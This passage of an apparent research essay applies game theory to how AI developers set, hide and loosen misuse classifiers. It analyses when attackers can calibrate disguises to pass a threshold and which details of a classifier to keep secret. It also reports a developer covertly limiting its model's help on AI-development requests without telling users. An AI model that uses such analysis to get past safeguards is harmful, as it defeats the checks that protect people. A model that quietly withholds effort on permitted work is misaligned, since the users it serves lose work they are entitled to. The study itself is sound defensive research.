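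They also point out that competition can push designers to the fixed point, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to its rivals. AI developers face similar pressure when they block more than current traffic seems to justify. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions.

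### Reputation and inspector leadership

A developer that meets many attackers has a reason to resist the temptation to depart from its detection rule, because later attackers can learn from what happened to earlier ones. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed one long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. The opponents all think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always takes a particular action. A patient enough player can imitate that type and do almost as well, in any equilibrium, as if it had bound itself to the action.

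The inspection game from the first section illustrates the proof. A user complies if they put the chance of a review above 40%. Suppose users begin with a 1% belief that the developer is a strict type that reviews everyone. Each time a user puts the chance of a review below 40% and the developer reviews, later users' belief in the strict type grows by a factor of more than 2.5. Five such surprises would raise it from 1% to above 97%. There can't be a sixth, because users would then put the chance of a review above 97% too. From then on, they comply as long as the developer keeps reviewing.

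This reputation doesn't help the developer in the inspection game. The developer loses 1 per user if it reviews everyone, the same as in equilibrium without any reputation. In the running example, committing to a fixed threshold doesn't help either, since the loss is 0.36, the same as under simultaneous play. In both games, the developer gains from commitment only if it can commit to a random rule.

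In the inspection game, that rule is to review 41% of accounts. Users then comply, and the developer loses 0.41 instead of 1. Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Maschler (1966) introduced it in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game*, and the survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir develops it further. The credibility problem also arises here, because a developer whose users all comply would avoid the 0.41 loss by reviewing no one.

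In *Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their theorem to random strategies, provided that opponents can infer the strategy statistically from what they see. Attackers would need to know what happened to roughly 250 accounts to tell a review rate of 41% from one of 35% with reasonable confidence, and most attackers know only what happened to their own. Even if the developer builds a reputation, it may not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, when opponents observe play imperfectly, a player's reputation for a strategy eventually disappears if the player would not keep to that strategy without a reputation to protect.

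A treaty can make an arms-control inspectorate more credible because the inspectors don't decide alone how much to inspect and don't keep the savings from a skipped visit. At an AI company, the managers who set the detection threshold also receive the complaints about false positives. The company could make its review rate more credible by hiring a fixed team, since it would have to pay the reviewers whether or not they found anything. But it can't incur the harm from false positives in advance, because each one annoys a customer when it happens, and the company can always avoid the next one by raising the threshold.

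### What frameworks, audits and laws cover

A promise to keep a particular threshold would not mean much on its own. The threshold is a number on a scale that the classifier defines, and retraining changes the scale, so a developer could keep the same threshold and still block half as many requests. In the running example, *u* is the amount of disguise an attacker needs, which measures how well the classifier performs. To match the model, a developer would have to promise that getting past its safeguards will take at least a certain amount of effort, and let somebody else check that it does.

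Published safety frameworks mostly commit developers to having safeguards of some kind. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company treats GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which requires additional safeguards. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the classifiers and plans to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests, and the requirement allows both. OpenAI also writes the framework, and the April 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to acknowledge such a change publicly.

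Anthropic's framework leaves the company similar discretion. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company found that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next tier of biological and chemical risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it kept the same safeguards for those risks. Anthropic also placed the model in the lower category of cyber risk in a separate compliance framework, while describing the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released. It loosened the cybersecurity classifier in the same release.

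Outside testers can check performance, but only for the version they test. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June retraining. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If two classifiers with different false positive rates can receive the same rating, the rating does little to hold the developer to a particular threshold. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

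Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to the safeguards on models that advance the frontier, and to share any new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse. Neither promise clearly covers a decision to relax a classifier on a model already in use.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks is also one-sided. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and can raise the resulting level at their discretion, but never lower it. The company says it will start deploying mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. This commits the company to respond to certain failures, but it doesn't limit how far the company can loosen a classifier when nobody has reported a jailbreak.

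California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law makes it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly, but it doesn't add a detection threshold to a framework that lacks one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but neither law sets an error rate for a classifier.

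### How developers have changed their classifiers

Developers had already begun to reduce false positives in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said its classifiers for weapons-related content produced half as many false positives as in May. In 2026, developers both tightened and loosened their classifiers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's warning that some users might find its stricter cybersecurity classifiers "annoying initially", which suggests the company already expected to relax them.

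| Date | Model | Change | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Stricter cybersecurity classifiers | Potential cyber risk |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Hidden limits on AI-development requests become visible | "Wrong tradeoff" |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | A bypass that Amazon researchers reported |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks | Too many false positives |
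| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Customer feedback, greater precision and a narrower scope |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Safeguards as robust as before |

Anthropic made its first change to Fable 5 within two days of launch. It had been limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the users concerned. After AI researchers protested, it told Fortune (2026) that it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, which it did not do. Keeping the restriction secret had not helped deter anyone, since people can't respond to a rule they don't know about.

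In the second June change, Anthropic tightened the classifier more than its own assessment of the risk required. It had found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 had. Under its later draft scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools counts as informational. The report of the bypass, however, had already led to the export controls that took the model out of service. The threat of losing the whole product is a much stronger reason to stay strict than the harm from one borderline answer. But that threat depends on incidents becoming public, and a government is less likely to notice a classifier that has gradually become too lenient.

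Anthropic had more or less planned the August relaxation from the start. It says the very broad biology classifier allowed it to release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise one. In June, it told Axios that it was being conservative at first and would improve the safeguards over time. The launch setting was clearly not a permanent commitment, and a patient attacker might have decided to wait. But Anthropic also says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If so, the company made its rule less burdensome to maintain without making attacks much easier, and there is hardly a credibility problem.

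The September change is a clearer case of a developer revising its rule. In July, Anthropic said it aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, which it classed as high-risk dual use. Two months later, it let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, and it announced no exception for those that other models miss. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities too, and it had warned in July that the classifiers might change. Still, anyone who had treated the published scope as a commitment would have been wrong by September.

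Help Net Security reports a further 60% drop in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. This November figure covers several products, while the September figure is an average per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two don't quite measure the same thing. If they did, only about a sixth of the original interventions would remain.

The company never says in these explanations that it relaxed a classifier because attacks had stopped, which is the temptation in the running example. A company would have little reason to admit this even if it were true. The explanations do show that complaints about false positives matter. Those complaints continue whether or not the classifier deters anyone, so they are enough to create the same pressure to relax it.

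Developers can reduce the pressure by relaxing the rule only for users they have verified. OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions have made good-faith work harder, and it offers verified users broader access. According to The Decoder, the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit for a known vulnerability, a middle tier writes one, and the most permissive version runs the attack against a test server.

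Anthropic measured the effect of a similar scheme on Claude Opus 5.5, using ten multistage hacking challenges with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defence tier | 46 of 50 | 4 |
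| Red-team tier | 0 of 50 | 34 |

In the running example, if verified users had suffered half of the harm from false positives, exempting them would cut the harm from keeping *u* at 0.6 from 0.36 to 0.18. The developer would then have half as much to gain by abandoning the rule for everyone else. However, an attacker who obtained a verified account would face the looser rule. Anthropic therefore generally requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it still blocks red-team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware.

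## What the attacker knows about the classifier

Most of the models above assume the attacker already knows the detection rule. Real attackers have to infer it from published descriptions, rumours and their own blocked requests, and they may get it wrong. Writers usually defend the assumption of full knowledge as cautious. It is cautious for some rules, but a rule that works by deterrence can perform worse against an attacker who knows less.

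### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker knows the classifier's rule comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it (translation quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Applied to a classifier, the argument has two premises. The first is that secrets leak, through insiders or through attackers' repeated attempts. The second is that a rule that holds up against an attacker who knows it will also hold up against one who doesn't. Kim and colleagues rely on the second premise when they call it conservative to assume that an attacker sees the whole audit policy.

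The principle allows some secrets. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can help to protect it, but warns against making secrecy the main protection. It adds that openness does not mean disclosing every detail. A cipher, for example, has a public method and a secret key. In the running example, the distribution of the random threshold corresponds to the method, and the drawn value corresponds to the key. If the drawn value leaks, the developer can draw another at once, whereas if the whole classifier leaks, the developer may have to retrain it.

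Researchers who test defences also use the principle to limit what a test may hide from the attacker. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) instead examines what a test may give to the defence. With the attack, prompts and defence unchanged, it found that the defence had a significant benefit in three of four cases or in none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot. A test can therefore give the attacker full knowledge and still overstate how well the defence works.

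### A rule that fails against a less informed attacker

In the running example, the attacker gains 0.6 from a successful attack and gives up *d* to disguise it by *d*. The attack passes if *d* is at least *u*. The table compares how three rules perform against attackers with different information. As before, an indifferent attacker does not attack.

| What the attacker knows or believes | Loss with *u* = 0 | Loss with *u* = 0.6 | Loss with *u* drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.6 |
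|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule but not the drawn value | 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Knows the exact value of *u* each time | 1 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| Wrongly believes *u* is uniform from 0 to 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Wrongly believes *u* is always 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The fixed threshold at 0.6 justifies the second premise. It blocks every disguise that could be worth making, so an attacker who misjudges it either stays away or fails. (Ignorance would still have a price if each blocked attempt cost the developer something to investigate, because attackers who didn't know the rule would make more of them.)

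With the random threshold, however, an attacker who believes that *u* never exceeds 0.3 expects a disguise of 0.3 to pass every time and leave a profit of 0.3. It actually passes half the time, which raises the defender's loss from 0.12 to 0.62. The attacker's average payoff is 0, the same as from staying away. Removing this tie would not solve the problem. If the defender drew *u* from 0 to 0.7, an informed attacker would strictly prefer to stay away, but the misinformed one would still get through 43% of the time and the loss would be about 0.59.

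The second premise holds in zero-sum games, where whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender, but misuse detection, as noted earlier, isn't zero-sum. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, recall that extra information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff in zero-sum games, and that no similar rule holds in other games.

In the row for *u* = 0, by contrast, an attacker who wrongly believes the threshold is strict stays away from a system with no working classifier, and the defender loses nothing. No honest rule does as well. But the defender loses 1 whenever somebody tests the bluff with an undisguised request. If the chance of such a test is above 12%, the random threshold is better than the bluff, and if it is above 36%, the fixed threshold is also better.

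Seeing each drawn threshold is worth 0.3 to the attacker on average, or half the value of a success, because the attacker can then match it exactly and keep 0.6 − *u*. If the threshold leaks to an attacker with probability λ, the defender's expected loss is 0.12 + λ, so the random threshold beats the fixed one only while λ is below 0.24. A fixed threshold is therefore better for a developer that can't keep the drawn threshold secret at least 76% of the time.

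All these figures assume that the attacker can predict a request's score. In practice, an attacker who learned the threshold would still have to guess how the classifier would score each wording, so a leaked threshold is less useful than the example implies.

### Bagwell's noisy signal

An attacker may also know what the rule is likely to be and get slightly unreliable evidence of what it actually is. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. The table uses the payoffs from his example, as reproduced by Turocy (2016) in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with labels that suit a classifier. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

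| | Attacker stays away | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rule** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Lenient rule** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The developer gets 1 more from the lenient rule than from the strict one, whatever the attacker does. So if the attacker can't see the rule, the developer chooses the lenient one, the attacker attacks, and the developer gets 4. If the attacker sees the rule perfectly before acting, the developer does better with the strict rule, because the attacker then stays away and the developer gets 5.

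Now suppose that the attacker receives a signal of which rule the developer chose, and the signal is right 99% of the time. If the attacker is certain that the developer chose the strict rule, a signal saying "lenient" must be one of the 1% that are wrong, so the attacker ignores it and stays away. But the developer could then choose the lenient rule and get 6, so the attacker's certainty was unjustified. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the developer is lenient and the attacker always attacks, which gives the developer 4. The same argument works if the signal is right 99.9999% of the time.

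In this game, the attacker's response no longer depends on the developer's choice of rule. This problem is different from the temptation to relax a classifier once attackers have gone, because the developer can't change the rule after choosing it.

### The reply from mixed strategies

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small.

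With a 99% accurate signal, the developer in that equilibrium is strict 99% of the time. A "lenient" signal is then as likely to be an error under the strict rule (0.99 × 0.01) as a correct report of the lenient rule (0.01 × 0.99). After a "lenient" signal, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away, and attacks 51% of the time, just often enough to keep the developer from preferring the lenient rule. After a "strict" signal, the attacker always stays away.

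| Accuracy of the signal | Developer is strict | Attacker attacks after a "lenient" signal | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 51% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 62.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 100% | 4.50 |

Turocy's calculations confirm that this equilibrium exists when the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. When the signal is right between one-quarter and three-quarters of the time, the developer's payoff is only 4. At one-quarter, the signal is wrong often enough to become informative again.

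At 99% accuracy there is a third equilibrium, in which the developer is strict only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Equilibrium analysis alone is therefore consistent with the developer keeping almost all of the advantage or almost none of it. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory for choosing among equilibria, and with it they select the one in which the developer gets close to 5. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, instead model how players learn. Only one of the learning processes they studied always leads to the outcome with commitment. The others can lead to the outcome without it, and in typical cases that is the only long-run outcome, even as the noise vanishes. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that small noise leaves at least one of the original equilibrium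 outcomes approximately intact, provided the payoffs have no accidental ties.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think the whole difficulty comes from the unrealistic assumption that the attacker already knows for certain what the developer did. That certainty makes the signal useless in Bagwell's pure equilibrium. If the attacker has any real doubt, perhaps about the developer's preferences or rationality, the signal is worth using, and the developer has a reason to influence it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite Maggi, who showed that commitment regains its value, even without randomisation, when the leader has private information about its own payoffs. A developer usually has such information. Outsiders don't know how much a false positive harms Anthropic, and the Fable classifiers changed four times in six months, so nobody could have been certain how strict they were without checking.

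They also analyse a case in which the follower either sees the leader's move perfectly or doesn't see it, and the leader knows only the probability of each. In their example, the leader commits if the chance of observation is at least three-quarters, and plays as if unobserved if it is two-thirds or less. The same calculation for the classifier game above gives a cut-off of one-half. If a share *p* of attackers know the rule and the rest expect it to be strict, the developer gets 5 from being strict and 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from switching to the lenient rule, which is no more than 5 when *p* is at least 0.5. A developer can therefore deter attackers who know nothing about its classifier if enough others know the rule, because it then gains nothing by switching to the lenient one.

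### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The game had the same incentives as the table above and paid 0.80 to 6.40 German marks per round. Half the students moved first. The others received a signal of the first mover's choice that was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the session. The first three sessions had 40 students each and ran for five rounds, with a new opponent in every round. A fourth session, with 22 students and 90% accuracy, ran for ten rounds. To produce the noise, each first mover drew a numbered chip from an urn, and the experimenters wrote the resulting signal on a sealed envelope that contained the true choice.

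In the table, the "commitment outcome" is a strict rule and an attacker who stays away, and the "no-commitment outcome" is a lenient rule and an attack.

| Accuracy of the signal | First movers who chose to commit, first round | Last round | Commitment outcome, all rounds | No-commitment outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
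| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

First movers learned to commit in the games with noise, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium implies that nearly all of those games would end in the no-commitment outcome. They committed more often when the signal was 99% accurate than when it was perfect, and Huck and Müller suspect that the students with the perfect signal got bored. Second movers treated the signal as the truth, ignoring only 16 of the 212 signals that the first mover had committed. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four treatments and again finds no support for Bagwell among experienced players. Müller's follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, attributes the results to the accuracy of the signal, not to players knowing who had moved first.

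The first rounds are probably the most relevant to misuse, because an attacker who gets banned has little chance to practise. In the two sessions with 90% accuracy, 11 of the 13 second movers who saw a "committed" signal in the first round responded as if it were true. The hesitation came from first movers who didn't expect their commitment to work. A developer has many more opportunities to learn than those students had, and its attackers may trust the evidence as much as the second movers did.

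But the experimenters told the students every payoff and the exact accuracy of the signal, and let the second movers open the envelopes once they had all decided. An attacker who reads about a classifier on a forum doesn't know whether the information is 99% or 60% accurate. The experiment is good evidence that slight noise doesn't destroy commitment, but it provides little evidence about the much larger uncertainty most attackers face.

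### When looking costs something

Attackers need time to learn about a classifier and may lose an account in the process. Várdy studied followers who can see the leader's move perfectly, but only if they pay. Without randomisation, any payment, however small, removes the leader's advantage for much the same reason as noise does. An attacker who is sure of the rule won't pay to check it, and a developer who knows nobody is checking will be lenient.

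With randomisation, his games also have an equilibrium that keeps the entire advantage if checking the rule reduces the attacker's payoff by a small enough amount. Suppose that the reduction is 0.01 for the rule in the table above. The developer uses the strict rule 99% of the time. Half the time, the attacker checks and attacks only if the rule is lenient. The other half, the attacker stays away without checking. A check has a 1% chance of finding the lenient rule, in which case attacking raises the attacker's payoff by 1, so the expected gain from checking exactly offsets the 0.01 reduction. The developer gets 5 from the strict rule and an average of 5 from the lenient one, so neither side gains by changing its strategy.

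This solution isn't always available. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two players, such as rival lobbyists, spend effort to win a prize. Each can choose any amount of effort and has exactly one best amount for any belief about the other, so the leader never randomises. The follower can then work out what the leader did and never pays to observe it, so the leader loses the whole advantage of commitment in every equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy's later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, finds the same in many standard games, but also that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for example if they make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

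The running example doesn't satisfy the conditions of the contest result, because the attacker's chance of success jumps when the disguise reaches the threshold. But a fixed threshold has a similar weakness. An attacker who is certain that *u* is 0.6 won't put any effort into checking it, so the defender could lower *u* without the attacker noticing.

Morgan and Várdy's comparison with tournaments is more useful to a developer. In their tournaments, a follower who pays to look sees the leader's result but not the effort behind it, just as a long jumper sees the distance of the previous jump. Because the result depends partly on luck, it is worth paying to see even when the effort is predictable. Commitment therefore keeps its full value if the cost of looking is small enough. Classifier training doesn't always turn out as planned, so an attacker who could predict exactly how strict a developer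 wanted to be would still learn something from the classifier's test results. On this argument, published test results support deterrence better than published intentions do.

### Secrecy and honest users

Research on strategic classification finds that secrecy can also increase a classifier's error. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study people who don't see the classifier and have to learn about it before they respond. They define the price of opacity as the classifier's error when it is hidden minus its error when it is public, and give a condition under which this price is strictly positive, so publishing the classifier reduces its error.

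An invented example shows how hiding a classifier can increase its errors. A bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 60. It knows that every applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points and is willing to do so to get a loan, so it sets the cut-off at 70. If the cut-off is public, everyone with a true score of 60 or more reaches 70 and gets a loan, nobody else does, and the bank makes no mistakes. If applicants wrongly believe that the cut-off is 65, those with true scores from 60 to 69 stay below 70, and the bank rejects them. If applicants believe it is 75, those with true scores from 60 to 64 think they can't reach it and don't try, so the bank rejects them.

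In both cases, the bank's only mistakes are rejecting qualified applicants. The bank had counted on these applicants to respond, but secrecy stopped them from responding correctly. Applicants with true scores below 60 fail whatever they believe.

The equivalent for a misuse classifier is an honest user whose request looks suspicious. A security engineer who knows roughly what triggers a block can explain the purpose of a request or leave out an unnecessary detail, while one who doesn't know may give up. The running example leaves out this harm to honest users. But the bank example doesn't imply that secrecy makes a misuse classifier worse at stopping attackers. The developer benefits when an attacker aims for the wrong threshold, unless accurate information would have deterred that attacker.

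*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, assumes that people share a prior belief about which classifier is in use. The designer may then reveal some true information about the classifier without disclosing it fully. Cohen and colleagues show that this partial release can improve accuracy, even though it also makes manipulation easier. In the bank example, announcing that the cut-off is at least 70 would correct the applicants who believed it was 65. The model requires people to start with sensible beliefs and update them correctly. This is a strong requirement, since Cohen and colleagues also show that calculating the best response is intractable in general.

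Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a designer who updates the classifier over many rounds. If people can't see the current version, they respond to a weighted average of past versions. In the worst case, the designer then makes 1/(1 − γ) or *k* times as many mistakes as with a public classifier. γ measures how long people remember past versions, and *k* is the largest number of different original profiles that people can alter to look the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

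This bound applies to an unfavourable sequence of people, so it is not a forecast that hiding a classifier will produce ten times as many errors. It also depends on people acting on old versions of the classifier. An honest user who avoids a subject because the classifier blocked it last month fits that condition quite well, as does an attacker who follows old advice. An attacker who tests requests before using them does not fit it, because they respond to the current version.

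The subjects in all three papers want a favourable decision, and many of them deserve one. Attackers also want a favourable decision, so the papers' description of manipulation applies to them too. The papers' assessment of gains and losses does not, because the correct decision for an attacker is always to block. The papers therefore give good reason to tell honest users more about a classifier, but much weaker reason to tell attackers more.

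### Who finds the weaknesses first

Secrecy also affects who looks for flaws. Park and Park model hackers who each choose a system to examine, hoping to be the first to find a weakness. Good hackers report weaknesses so the owner can fix them, while bad ones exploit or sell them. Only closed systems are costly to examine. A hacker's chance of being first is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone examining the same system. Good and bad hackers have the same distribution of skill, but a discovery tends to be worth more to the bad ones.

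Suppose a discovery is worth 2 to a researcher and 10 to a criminal, and examining a closed system costs 3. The researcher won't examine it, because the cost exceeds the value of the discovery. The criminal will examine it if the chance of making the discovery first is above 30%. If the system were open, both could look, and with equal skill the researcher would be first half the time. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad hackers are more likely to make the discovery first when the system is closed than when it is open, in every equilibrium.

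The number of hackers matters because a system that nobody examines is safe. Park and Park argue that the number needn't be large. If the expected number examining a system is five, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. The result also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. It doesn't automatically extend to open systems that cost everybody a little to examine, though Park and Park believe that these would still be safer in practice.

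A developer can apply this to a classifier without publishing a threshold. Park and Park count legal protection for researchers and payments for reported flaws as forms of openness, and both make it less risky or more rewarding for well-meaning people to look for flaws. The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June is an example of what a developer wants from such people, since Anthropic could retrain the classifier against it. The model is less informative about the threshold itself, because a threshold isn't a flaw that someone can report and the developer can remove, and an outsider who learns it has discovered nothing the developer didn't know.

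### Defences that work better unseen

In some security games, the defender gains more from hiding part of its defence than from committing publicly. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) models a defender that can disguise some of its resources, like police officers in plain clothes, and finds that either secrecy or public commitment can be better, depending on the payoffs. In equilibrium, the attacker sees the visible resources and correctly infers what else may be there. The advantage of secrecy therefore doesn't depend on the attacker having false beliefs, as a bluff like *u* = 0 does.

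*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) varies what the attacker sees while keeping the rest of the game the same. An intruder is already somewhere in a computer network and wants to reach a valuable target. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, places a limited number of detectors, and returns at random times. The intruder can take several steps between visits. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching the target before the defender's next visit.

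| Case | What the attacker knows | How Kouam and Rass interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | Exactly where the detectors are | Worst case, for instance after an insider leak |
| Belief-based | Probabilities learned from how often the defender uses each location | Partial reconnaissance |
| Blind | Nothing, so the attacker treats all placements as equally likely | Best case, with defences fully hidden |

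They found that limiting the attacker's reconnaissance helps the defender, and that a defender who can't hide completely can recover some of the loss by shaping what the attacker infers from past placements. They tested the methods on attack graphs (maps of how one compromise leads to another) for a network and two industrial robots.

Even in a zero-sum game, a defense planned for a fully informed attacker can work poorly against a less informed one. Suppose a defender can guard one of two routes. An unguarded attack succeeds 90% of the time on route A and 80% on route B, and a guarded attack always fails. If attackers can see the guard, the defender should guard A, because they will then take B and succeed 80% of the time instead of 90%. If attackers can't see the guard and 90% of them take B out of habit, guarding A lets 72% of attacks succeed, which is within the 80% limit it guarantees,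 but guarding B would let only 9% succeed.

Kouam and Rass restrict the defender to fixed placements because they consider random ones hard to implement. This restriction makes secrecy look more valuable. If the defender could choose placements at random and keep each day's choice hidden, an attacker in a zero-sum game would gain nothing from knowing the best probabilities. In the two-route example, guarding A with probability 9/17 holds the attacker to about 42% on either route, even if the attacker knows that probability. The defender only has to hide where the guard is today or, in the running example, which threshold was drawn.

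### What to publish and what to withhold

The case for secrecy is clearest for a request's exact score and the threshold it has to meet. An attacker who knew both would know exactly how much disguise to use, which raises the loss in the running example from 0.12 to 1.12 when the threshold is random. The arguments for openness don't require publishing either one. Under Kerckhoffs's principle they count as a key, which is meant to stay secret, and honest users can manage with a description of what the classifier looks for. The same applies to which conversations a human will review, but not to roughly how many.

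| Information | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects the classifier covers | Honest users can adjust, and attackers can't respond to a rule they don't know exists | Attackers learn which subjects it doesn't cover |
| Effort needed to get past it in tests | Attackers who expect a weak defence learn otherwise | A poor result invites attacks |
| Distribution of a random threshold, or overall review rate | Deterrence depends on attackers knowing it | A rule that doesn't deter informed attackers does better if they misjudge it |
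| Drawn threshold, scores, or conversations chosen for review | Honest users could see how far they are from passing | Attackers can match or avoid them exactly |

Whether to publish the distribution and the test results is a harder question. A developer who takes the commitment view publishes both, because attackers who don't know about the random threshold have to guess, and the developer loses 0.5 in the running example if their guess is too optimistic. A developer who prefers secrecy would withhold both and hope that attackers overestimate the classifier. Which is right depends on how good the classifier is. If an informed attacker would stay away, accurate information can't make things worse and may deter someone who would otherwise have attacked. The developer's best hope is that attackers are misinformed if an informed one would attack and succeed.

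Attackers can follow this reasoning too. If developers with strong classifiers publish their test results, silence from the others suggests that their classifiers are weak, which makes bluffing harder. A developer with a mediocre result would then publish as well, to avoid being taken for one with a terrible result. This works only if outsiders believe the results, which is another reason to have somebody else run the tests.

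The case for openness is clearest for a classifier's scope. Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request let engineers know what to expect without showing attackers how to word a request. They also show attackers what the classifier doesn't cover, such as captcha solving, but an attacker could discover that with a single request.

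## What the defender knows about the attacker

To work out the best commitment, a defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs and how the attacker chooses. The running example assumes four things that a real developer has to guess: success is worth exactly 0.6 to the attacker, a disguise of *d* lowers the attacker's payoff by exactly *d*, staying away is worth 0, and the attacker always chooses a best response. The defender draws *u* from the range 0 to 0.6 because of these assumptions.

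Suppose success is really worth 0.7 to the attacker. A disguise of 0.6 still passes every time, so it now gives the attacker a net gain of 0.1, more than any smaller disguise would. The attacker uses it, and the defender loses 1.12 instead of 0.12. Drawing *u* from 0 to 0.7 would have deterred this attacker for a loss of about 0.163. The table shows the loss for other values, assuming ties are broken in the defender's favour.

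| True value of success | Loss with *u* from 0 to 0.6 | Loss with *u* from 0 to 0.7 | Loss with *u* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.163 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.163 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.163 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.163 | 0.333 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.163 | 1.333 |

Planning for a value of success of 0.7 when the true value is 0.6 adds about 0.04 to the defender's loss, while planning for 0.6 when it is 0.7 adds about 0.96. A defender in doubt should therefore lean towards overestimating the attacker. This also means leaning towards underestimating the cost of disguise, because only the ratio of the value of success to that cost matters. A new tool that cut the cost of disguise by one-seventh would have the same effect as raising the value of success from 0.6 to 0.7.

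No threshold can deter an attacker who values success above 1, because a disguise of 1 gets past every threshold and still leaves a net gain. But the defender can make such an attacker succeed less often. If success is worth 1.2, the defender could switch the classifier off for a random fifth of requests and draw *u* from 0.04 to 1 for the rest. The attacker then gains 0.24 on average from an undisguised attack, more than from any disguised one, but the attack passes only one time in five. The defender loses about 0.48, compared with 1 with no classifier. However, few developers would agree to let undisguised attacks through on purpose, and the method fails if the attacker can try again.

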